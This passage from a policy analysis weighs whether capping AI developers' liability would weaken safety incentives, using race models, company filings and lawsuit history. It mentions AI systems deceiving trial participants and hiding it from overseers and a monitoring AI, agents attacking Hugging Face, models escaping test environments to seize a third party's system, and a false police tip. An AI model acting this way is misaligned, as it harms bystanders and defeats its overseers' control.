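Anthropic's finances have changed the most. Trout put its annualized revenue at about $2 billion and its valuation at about $60 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it took in $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its October filing for a stock market listing showed $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

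Anthropic then went public at $83 a share (Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), above the $70 to $78 estimated in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Together with a private placement, the sale raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Adding this to the earlier sum gives roughly $250 billion, less whatever the company has spent in the meantime.

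| Company | Position in mid-2025 | Position in late 2026 | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Net assets in the hundreds of billions | More cash than Anthropic at the end of June | Yes |
| Microsoft and Meta | Net assets in the hundreds of billions | Less cash than Anthropic at the end of June | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion | Valued at $1.5 trillion, with perhaps $250 billion in cash | Yes |
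| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion | Seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion | Probably, by raising capital |

The cash comparisons come from *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), which found that among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash than Anthropic. Cash understates what Microsoft and Meta could pay, because they also own data centers and earn large profits. OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge, because the $1.25 trillion is a reduced target valuation for a private share sale, which is little evidence of how much money the company has.

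Anthropic also has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure over the next two decades, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In an American bankruptcy, accident victims usually rank alongside ordinary suppliers and behind lenders who hold collateral. Suppose a company had 250 left, owed its victims 200, and owed suppliers 300 for broken contracts. If they all ranked equally, each would receive half of what it was owed, and the victims would lose 100.

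Those obligations affect compensation more than deterrence. Shareholders lose their whole investment in a bankruptcy however the creditors divide the remaining assets, so they have just as much reason to avoid one.

The rise in Anthropic's wealth weakens the main defense of low caps. A cap the size of the American nuclear scheme, a little over $16 billion, would have made little difference to a startup that could not pay $20 billion. The same cap would now be far below what Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta could pay. In the worked example, a company with 250 at stake spends enough on prevention to cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.08%. With a cap of 16, it spends nothing on prevention and the chance stays at 1%.

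### Future profits, new capital and smaller harms

Counting assets alone understates what a company has to lose. Trout points out that the standard model ignores future profits, the privileges a company loses in bankruptcy, and anything its leaders value besides money. Future profits matter most here because they can make a cap harmful even when it exceeds the company's assets.

Suppose the developer with assets of 100 also expects future profits worth 400 to its owners. With unlimited liability, a catastrophe bankrupts the company and the owners lose all 500. With a cap of 150, the company can borrow the missing 50 from investors, because the business is still worth 400 once it has paid. The owners then lose only 150. The cap had no effect in the simple model, but here it makes a catastrophe more than three times as likely.

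This result depends on the business surviving the catastrophe. If customers leave and the government shuts the company down, the 400 disappears whatever the law on damages, and the cap hardly matters:

| Rule | Chance if the business survives a payment it can afford | Chance if the catastrophe destroys the business anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Cap of 150 | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| Cap of 60 | 0.33% | 0.043% |

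Much of the disagreement about caps for rich developers is about which column is closer to the truth. A developer whose model had killed thousands of people might well fail. One whose model had caused a few hundred billion dollars of business losses might keep most of its customers if the economy relied on its models, and its government might want it to continue. A company already close to failure has little future profit to protect in either case.

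Anthropic's share sale shows that a leading developer can raise enormous sums, but those investors were paying for growth. Investors asked to pay accident victims would put in money only if the company would be worth more than the bill afterward. Trout describes how this could fail for OpenAI. Its backers might invest again, or they might seize collateral and try to sell their shares, and a fire sale could quickly force the company into bankruptcy. A company may therefore be unable to raise capital after the kind of incident that requires it.

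Most harms are much smaller than a leading developer's assets, and liability deters these in the ordinary way. It can also help prevent catastrophes when one precaution prevents both kinds of harm. Suppose a monitoring system costs 1.5 a year and would stop both an ordinary incident with a 5% chance of doing 20 of harm and a catastrophe with a 1% chance of doing 1,000. A developer with assets of 100 saves 1 in expected damages on each, so it buys the system, although it would not do so for the catastrophe alone.

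A cap can undo this even if it is well above the ordinary harm. With a cap of 40, the developer would still pay in full for the ordinary incident, but its expected damages without the system would be only 1.4, so it would not buy the system and 11 of expected harm would remain.

Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent modest harms may do little to prevent catastrophes. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice would not stop an agent from copying itself to other computers.

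### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes to solve the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay earlier, while they still can. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) to reflect the expected harm from the possible catastrophe.

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and hides this from its human overseers and the AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive another $20 million.

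In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that punitive damages would cover only harms too large for anyone to collect on, and ordinary damages would cover the rest. He believed that the largest insurance policies at the time were around $10 billion, and suggested starting with a low dividing line between the two kinds of harm. A developer could raise the line by proving that it had more coverage, for instance $100 billion.

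American courts would probably resist awarding such punitive damages. Punitive damages usually require proof of malice or recklessness, which is hard to show when a model misbehaves unexpectedly. The Constitution's due process clause also limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable, and the ratio in the clinical trial example is 200 to 1. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could relax the recklessness requirement, and notes that some precedents support high ratios. A statute could change that requirement, but an ordinary statute cannot override the constitutional limit.

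*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) also raises the due process problem and adds practical objections. Harms that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to identify, courts' estimates would be improvised and vary widely, and developers would get only a noisy signal about what to fix. Developers might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Trout would prefer that the government charge developers a fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk.

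Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk needs some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least has the evidence of an actual failure. Jury estimates needn't be accurate in each case, so long as they are not consistently too high or too low. This is a good answer to the complaint about noise, but a weaker one to the worry that developers will not know which precautions would have reduced the award.

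The scheme also needs enough near misses, or warning shots. In the clinical trial example, the $2 billion award is the right size only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion. If only one in a hundred did, it would have to be $200 billion, and the judgment-proof problem would return for all but the richest companies. A $10 billion cap that covered punitive damages would leave the $2 billion award intact but cut the larger ones by half or more.

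Weil concedes that the scheme would not work well if warning shots were rare, or if the people running AI companies expected them to be. Liability could even push developers to eliminate the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. To prevent this, Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

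The attack on Hugging Face resembles the cases Weil has in mind, in which the losses are small but the failure might have done far more damage. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack cost Hugging Face $5 million and a jury found that the agents had posed a 0.1% chance of doing $300 billion of harm. The punitive award would be $300 million, which OpenAI could surely pay. The attack shows that warning shots can happen, but we cannot tell from one incident how many to expect before a catastrophe. They would be rarest for a model that behaved well until it could do enormous harm, and its developer might not be sued until the damages were more than it could pay.

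## Would a cap speed up the race between developers?

A cap would probably speed up the race, because it would limit what each covered developer could owe for harm caused by rushing. How much faster they would go depends on how the liability compares with the gain from being first. If the winner stands to gain trillions of dollars, even unlimited liability would do little to slow developers, so capping it would change little.

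### How haste spreads

Suppose two developers have similar models ready for release. Three more months of testing would cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 0.5% to 0.1%, reducing expected harm by $4 billion. Waiting costs a developer $1 billion in lost business if its rival also waits, and $3 billion if the rival releases at once and signs up the customers.

With full liability, testing saves each developer $4 billion, so each tests whatever its rival does. With a cap of $100 billion, testing saves only $0.4 billion, and both release immediately. With a cap of $500 billion, testing saves $2 billion, and each developer tests only if it expects the other to test. A rumor that one plans to release immediately could then be enough to make both do so.

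A developer may lose much more than this by waiting. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, lists market share, easier access to capital and possibly geopolitical power among the gains from being first. Safety work also uses chips and money that could otherwise make the model more capable. For similar reasons, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken the others' reasons to be careful.

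In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The board of an AI company may behave differently from people playing a game. But Anthropic's policy now promises to delay dangerous models only while the company believes it has a "significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

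### A formal race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. When µ is small, the outcome depends mostly on how much safety each team gives up.

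The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is that the team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and its AI is now less likely to succeed when it does, which loses ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

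s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. At this point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

With three teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/3, and the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the three teams were half as hostile, it would fall to 33%. If they instead learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, it rises from 67% to 75%, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, skimps more on safety.

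### Adding liability to the model

Armstrong and colleagues did not include liability, but there is an obvious place for it. Let the winner pay damages L after a disaster, measured as a multiple of what success is worth. The winner's payoff from a disaster is then −L instead of 0. Winning becomes less attractive, because it brings a risk of having to pay, and skimping becomes more expensive. Repeating the calculation gives

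s = [L + µ(1 + L)/n] / (e + L),

again with a maximum of 1. More liability means more safety whenever safety is incomplete. With three teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| What success is worth | $1 trillion of liability | Cap of $100 billion | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0% | 17% | 67% |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 58% | 67% |
| $10 trillion | 58% | 66% | 67% |

A cap does the most damage in the middle row, where the liability and the prize are about the same size. In the bottom row, the prize is so large that $1 trillion of liability barely restrained developers even without a cap, so a cap adds only 8 percentage points.

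The model also separates a developer's own response to a cap from its response to its rivals. In the middle row, each team's safety level is 0.83 before the cap. If one team adjusted to the cap while the others kept their safety levels the same, it would choose 0.64. When all three adjust to the cap and to one another, each chooses 0.42. About half of the fall therefore comes from the race, and a calculation for a single developer would leave that half out.

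These percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. Each team chooses its level of safety once, without seeing the others' choices, and only one kind of disaster is possible. The table also assumes that the winner could pay $1 trillion, which is more cash than any developer now has.

### Does a shared disaster restrain anyone?

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers would not slow down without the threat of lawsuits, even though a catastrophe would hurt them too. The paper's model is one of the few recent race models to include liability. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Each player loses D in a disaster, whoever caused it. Since D appears in both the payoff from leading and the payoff from following, it cancels out when a player compares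 the two. A larger shared disaster therefore does not delay deployment.

Private liability does not cancel, because only the player that deploys has to pay it. If the loser of the race gets nothing, Tan's threshold for deploying is

V = [I + (1 − π)L] / π,

where V is the value of the system, I is the cost of deploying it, π is the chance that it is safe, and L is the private liability. Take a system that costs $50 billion to deploy and is 90% likely to be safe. With $1 trillion of liability, the race starts once the system is worth about $167 billion. With a cap of $100 billion it starts at $67 billion, and with no liability at $56 billion.

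Tan finds that liability must be 2D for the players to wait as long as society would want, because each of the two players loses D. Tan admits that nobody could post this much for a global disaster, but adds that smaller amounts still help.

Tan's "private liability" is collateral that the developer posts in advance and forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the formula, however, the developer loses the collateral only when the system turns out to be unsafe, as with ordinary damages. So the formula is a better guide to the effect of a cap than Tan's description suggests.

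The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, its rival will still deploy an equally dangerous system. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses once it gets too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible.

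Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the companies only their own profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if they also bore some of society's losses. Liability makes them bear those losses, so a cap could make restraint impossible for two companies that could otherwise have sustained it. A cap would not change the behavior of two companies far above or below the threshold where restraint becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when companies can hide their internal progress, as they largely can today.

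### Cheaper capital

A cap might also speed up the race by making capital cheaper. Shareholders should want a higher return to make up for the risk that damages bankrupt a developer. A cap would reduce that extra return, and developers would buy more chips.

A cap reduces a developer's cost of capital only slightly if a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and has a 0.2% chance each year of a catastrophe that would wipe out its shareholders. Their expected loss is $3 billion a year, or 0.2% of their investment. If liability were capped at $100 billion and the business survived, their expected loss would be $0.2 billion a year. The return they require would fall by a little under 0.2 percentage points, saving the developer about $190 million a year on each $100 billion raised. If investors thought the yearly chance was 2%, the saving would be about $1.9 billion.

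A cap would also reduce the financial reward for safety. If the same developer cut its risk from 0.2% to 0.02%, and investors could tell, it would save about $180 million a year on each $100 billion without a cap, but only $12 million with one.

There appears to be no published estimate of how a cap would affect AI developers' cost of capital, but there are two reasons to doubt that the effect would be large. Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range with no cap in force, so the prospect of unlimited damages evidently did not keep investors away. A pension fund that owns shares in the whole market would also gain less from a cap than it seems, because it owns many of the companies that would bear the uncompensated losses.

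More money would not necessarily increase the risk of disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

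### The fear of falling behind

A cap might add little speed, mainly because developers may hardly think about liability. Trout argues that for many startups the most salient threat to survival is losing ground to competitors. A startup that stalls may lose its investors and then have to close or sell to owners who want even faster growth. A lawsuit after a rare catastrophe is a more remote worry. This fits Trout's doubt, mentioned earlier, that a large cash reserve would change how OpenAI's and xAI's chief executives behave.

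Competition rewards developers for fixing everyday errors but does little to prevent catastrophes. Trout supports this with a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer respondents answered "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included biased AI, which Trout reads as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey measured researchers' opinions, so it is only indirect evidence of what companies do.

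The argument about survival has weakened for Anthropic, which now has perhaps $250 billion in cash, but the argument about market share has not. The bottom row of the table above supports Trout, since a large enough prize outweighs any liability a company could pay. Some developers may also discount liability because they trust themselves. In Tan's model, a developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which grows with the size of the potential disaster. Suppose it thinks its own system is 99% likely to be safe and the rival's only 90%, each player would lose $1 trillion in a disaster, and deployment costs $50 billion. It would deploy at once even if it owed another $1 trillion in damages for causing a disaster. Only a liability above $4 trillion would give it a reason to wait.

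Liability can still help when the prize is the bigger force. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of the prize from that of the shared loss in a model of three labs. When the labs race, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two share the loss. If each lab had to count all of it, the chance would fall to 33%. Removing the contest for the prize instead would cut it to 12%, and a common rule on speed would cut it to 6%.

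So the contest matters more, but the labs race that hard only when both forces are present. Gan counts only the labs' own losses, so making them pay for harm to others would slow them further. The numbers are illustrative, though. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so the model cannot show that the contest drives real companies.

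In other models, too, charging companies for harm does not end the race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause premature deployment even when the companies' joint interests match society's, though companies sometimes wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, finds that a tax equal to the social harm only partly corrects early release. If full liability leaves much of the race in place, a cap can worsen only the part that liability was restraining.

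### Rivals beyond the reach of American courts

Defenders of caps can also argue that liability slows only the developers that American courts can reach. A Chinese developer with no American assets might ignore a judgment, so strict American liability would give it the lead. Weil (2024) accepts much of this in *The limits of liability*. Foreign developers would still be liable for harming Americans, but enforcement would be hard, and some development might move to countries with weaker laws. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Liability would also do little to restrain a government that ran its own AI program.

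The race model can show what is at stake. Take one American and one foreign team, with µ = 1, e = 1 and a prize of $1 trillion, and make only the American team liable:

| American liability | American safety | Foreign safety | Chance the American team wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Cap of $100 billion | 0.58 | 0.55 | 47% | 44% |
| $1 trillion | 0.92 | 0.76 | 36% | 18% |

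Liability for the American team makes the foreign team more careful, even though it owes nothing, because a slower rival gives it less reason to rush. A cap does improve the American team's chance of finishing first, as its defenders say, but that includes cases where the American team's AI causes the disaster. The chance that the American team wins and its AI succeeds is 33% with $1 trillion of liability and 27% with the cap. A cap makes sense here only for someone who thinks a foreign success would be worse than a disaster.

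The real contest could go differently. A foreign government might want to win for reasons unrelated to American haste, or American developers might move abroad. The main question is still how the foreign team would respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues similarly that when a country races, its opponents become more likely to race.

### Harm done by a rival

Liability also cannot make a company pay for harm that results from a race it provokes. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model and training methods. Lagging companies catch up, the leaders feel pressure and take less care, and one of them causes an accident. Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make the first developer pay for that accident.

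A cap widens this gap. In the example of the two developers deciding whether to test, a fully liable company keeps testing after its rival has released, so the rival's early release adds no further harm. With a cap of $500 billion, the company stops testing, which adds $4 billion of expected harm. It would pay $2 billion of that, and neither company would pay the rest.

Joint liability for a bankrupt rival's unpaid damages, described earlier, would close some of the gap by giving each developer a financial reason not to push the other companies in the scheme into recklessness. Friedman would have riskier companies pay larger shares. An ordinary cap would defeat this plan because nobody would owe the damages above it. A legislature could instead cap what each company owes and have its competitors pay the excess, roughly as reactor operators do under the Price-Anderson Act.

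## Do possible catastrophe lawsuits change training and release decisions?

There is little public evidence that the threat of catastrophe lawsuits changes training or release decisions. Developers delayed, paused or withdrew several models in 2025 and 2026, citing theft, misuse, models escaping their test environments and, once, a government order. None cited fear of a lawsuit over a catastrophe. Companies seem to respond to lawsuits over harm that has already happened, but most of those claims are too small for a cap to affect. If the threat of catastrophe lawsuits has little influence on developers, a cap would change little today.

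### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks to investors. In its prospectus, or S-1, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that its models' outputs, its autonomous agents and its customers' uses of the technology could all lead to claims for negligence, product liability or failure to warn (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Anthropic added that it is not yet known whether the law will treat an AI system as a product or a service, and that the answer could affect how much it owes.

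Anthropic's contracts limit what customers can claim, which acts as a private liability cap. But the company warned that these limits may not be "enforceable or adequate" when an agent causes the harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The limits also do not bind people who have not signed the contracts.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal losses, however large. A company that took catastrophic claims very seriously would probably hesitate to sign such indemnities, unless they cover only narrow risks such as copyright.

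Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic one (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to Sellers, insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright suit against the company. In principle, a developer without enough insurance has more reason to prevent a disaster, because its shareholders bear the loss until the company's money runs out.

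Such warnings are not evidence that Anthropic trained or released any model differently. Shareholders can sue a company that hid an important risk, so its lawyers have every reason to list whatever they can think of. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus takes up more than 90 pages, compared with 38 in SpaceX's (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Liability clearly influenced that length, but through the familiar threat of a shareholder suit.

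The older technology companies are vaguer. Microsoft warned in its 2024 annual report that problems with AI could cause "reputational or competitive harm or liability," and Alphabet and Meta have also listed legal liability alongside damage to their brands. These companies have many other businesses, so a sentence or two about AI liability does not reveal how seriously their executives take it.

Anthropic also described costs that a cap on damages would not limit. A severe incident could bring regulatory costs and damage customers' trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A rival's accident could also hurt the company by provoking a public backlash and sweeping regulation of the industry. If Anthropic's executives worry most about these costs, they would have much the same reason to be careful with or without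 a cap.

### Why developers paused or held back models

The table lists the main delays, pauses and restrictions for which a developer gave a public reason.

| When | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish | It wanted more safety tests and could not recall the weights afterward |
| April 2026 | Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from the public | The model was too dangerous for general release |
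| June 2026 | Anthropic's two most powerful models went offline | A federal order |
| By October 2026 | Anthropic put off pre-training its next base model for more than a month | It was strengthening protections against theft |
| By October 2026 | Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments | Models had reached real computer systems during tests |
| September 20 to October 1, 2026 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

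Anthropic's delay to pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, is the clearest case of a developer slowing its own work. The company wanted to prevent the theft of its model weights and other intellectual property, according to Almazora. A thief could use stolen weights to hurt people, and victims might then sue Anthropic. But the theft would also let a rival get technology that cost billions of dollars to develop, so Anthropic had enough reason to delay even without the risk of a lawsuit. Anthropic warned investors that similar pauses could postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead.

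Security also explains OpenAI's pause in September. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI attributed the pause to the research model's internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In theory, liability should encourage spending on such precautions against catastrophe. The pause began five days after Bessent's testimony to Congress, so political pressure may have played a part, although the timing alone cannot establish this.

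Anthropic's suspended tests had actually harmed outsiders. Almazora reports that four of its models escaped their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, after an error left them connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic notified everyone affected. The damages this person could have claimed were surely tiny compared with the cost of suspending the tests, so liability for this incident cannot explain the suspension. The next escape could have been far worse, and fear of having to pay for it may have contributed to the decision. Anthropic may also have worried about regulators, or about investors a few weeks before the share sale.

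Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos was the first time it had publicly judged a model too risky to release, according to Fortune (2026), which suggested that this unusual stance might benefit the company in the long run. OpenAI had initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because people might use it to write convincing fake text. OpenAI was then a small laboratory with little money to lose in court, so the practice of withholding models began before catastrophic damages were a realistic threat to anyone in the industry.

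Regulation had the most direct effect. On June 12, 2026, the federal government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models, and they were still offline when the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* discussed the order later that month. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that this kind of regulation had discouraged research and that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. Such an order takes effect immediately and does not depend on the company's assets or on any liability cap.

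A developer's public reasons for its decisions may understate the role of liability. If a company said it had delayed a model for fear of injuring people, a future victim's lawyer could use the statement to argue that the company had foreseen the danger. The company's lawyers would prefer a phrase such as "more testing." That reason can also be true and still stem from fear of damages, since a company that expects to pay for accidents will test more.

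Suppose a one-month delay would cost a developer $2 billion in lost business, and a catastrophe would bankrupt it and destroy the $1.5 trillion that its owners have invested. The delay would be worthwhile for financial reasons alone if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.13 percentage points. If liability were capped at $16 billion and the business survived the accident, the delay would have to cut the chance by 12.5 points. A pause like Anthropic's could therefore make financial sense under unlimited liability when the danger is serious, but almost never under a cap of that size. Nobody outside the companies knows whether executives make such calculations.

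Anthropic reserves the right to delay, restrict or withhold a model based on its test results, EconoTimes reports. Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, concluded that the company will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research. Both points fit the view that developers fear falling behind more than they fear paying damages.

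### Lawsuits over harm that has already happened

Lawsuits by the families of teenagers offer better evidence that liability can change an AI product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case continue and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, which are the core of its business.

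The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI promised parental controls in a post that day and launched them about five weeks later.

These changes followed lawsuits, but other pressures arrived at almost the same time. Character.AI's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, after OpenAI had promised its controls but before it launched them. Meta restricted how its chatbots talk to teenagers in August 2025, after Reuters reported on internal rules that had allowed romantic conversations with children and Senator Hawley opened an investigation. The bad publicity and the investigation were apparently enough to change Meta's policy. The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI may have mattered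 mainly because they attracted the same kind of attention.

The most recent suits are too new to have had much effect. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it already had "industry-leading age-specific protections." More than a dozen private suits are also pending.

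California's suit is closer to a catastrophe case. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). But OpenAI had already paused its training and resumed it with tighter controls by then, so the suit cannot have prompted those changes. From July onward, OpenAI might have expected to be sued, which could have influenced it, but the timing fits equally well with the company being alarmed by what its agents had done.

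Government officials also act without going to court. Anthropic disclosed in October that during testing one of its models had sent police a false tip about a homicide investigation in Philadelphia, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force issued its warning to AI companies after this disclosure, Stanciuc reports. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Anthropic about consumer protection, privacy and product safety. A company that then improves its safeguards has several reasons to do so, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

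Even if lawsuits caused the changes to teenagers' chatbots, that would be little evidence of how a cap affects developers, because a single family's claim would fall far below it. The changes also cost little compared with delaying a frontier model. A developer that adds parental controls to avoid another wrongful-death suit might still be unwilling to spend heavily on preventing something that has never happened. State suits can also lead a judge to order a company to change its product, which a cap on damages would not prevent.

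### Evidence from medical implants

Research on medical implants offers a cleaner test of how large companies respond to liability. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants coated with a material made from Teflon that it bought from the chemical maker DuPont. Each implant contained only a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon, so at five cents each, even 100,000 implants would have earned DuPont $5,000. The implants broke down in patients' bodies, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money. DuPont eventually won, but its defense took about a decade and cost more than $40 million.

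DuPont and other big suppliers responded by refusing or restricting sales to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured the effect on new inventions with a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in patents for implants with the change in patents for other medical devices, which escaped the surge in lawsuits. Anything that affected all medical devices, such as a recession, should cancel out. Patenting of implants fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers, the family of materials that includes Teflon, did not change significantly.

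This is good evidence that liability can change what large companies do even when they are likely to win in court. But the change was in activity level rather than care. Vitek designed the implants, so DuPont had little power to make them safer, and its only real choice was whether to sell. Leaving also cost DuPont almost nothing because the implants brought in so little revenue, so the loss fell on implant makers and on patients who might have benefited from new devices.

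Unlike DuPont, a frontier developer designs the product, so it can take more care, and it cannot easily leave the business because AI is most of what it sells. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, expected damages would have to reach tens of billions of dollars a year before abandoning frontier models made financial sense. A closer comparison with DuPont might be a company that earns only a little from a risky use of AI. For example, a cloud provider might close the account of one small customer that builds hacking agents.

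A second study by Galasso and Luo, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, looks at companies that design the product that injures people. It found that after patients sued over a type of medical device, its makers introduced fewer new products of that type. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and the companies did not patent less. The lawsuits also appear to have pushed them toward safer devices. If frontier developers respond similarly, liability would change which models they release and how carefully they build them, without stopping their research.

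Both studies, however, concern injuries that had already led to lawsuits. A device maker can estimate next year's claims from past ones, but a frontier developer facing its first catastrophe has none to use. The medical evidence therefore probably overstates how strongly remote lawsuits affect such a developer. The evidence also supports liability limits in one respect. Congress responded to the shortage of materials with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects suppliers from most suits over implants they did not design. Limiting liability made sense there because the suppliers could do little to reduce the danger, but that reasoning does not apply to a company that trains a frontier model.

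### Where better evidence could come from

The public record is weak evidence for or against an effect. It contains no clear case of a developer delaying a model because of possible catastrophic damages, but such an effect could easily be invisible. In the worked example, a company with $250 billion at stake spends about $500 million a year on preventing a catastrophe, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's recent annualized revenue. An outsider could not identify this spending in the company's accounts or tell how much of it was due to liability.

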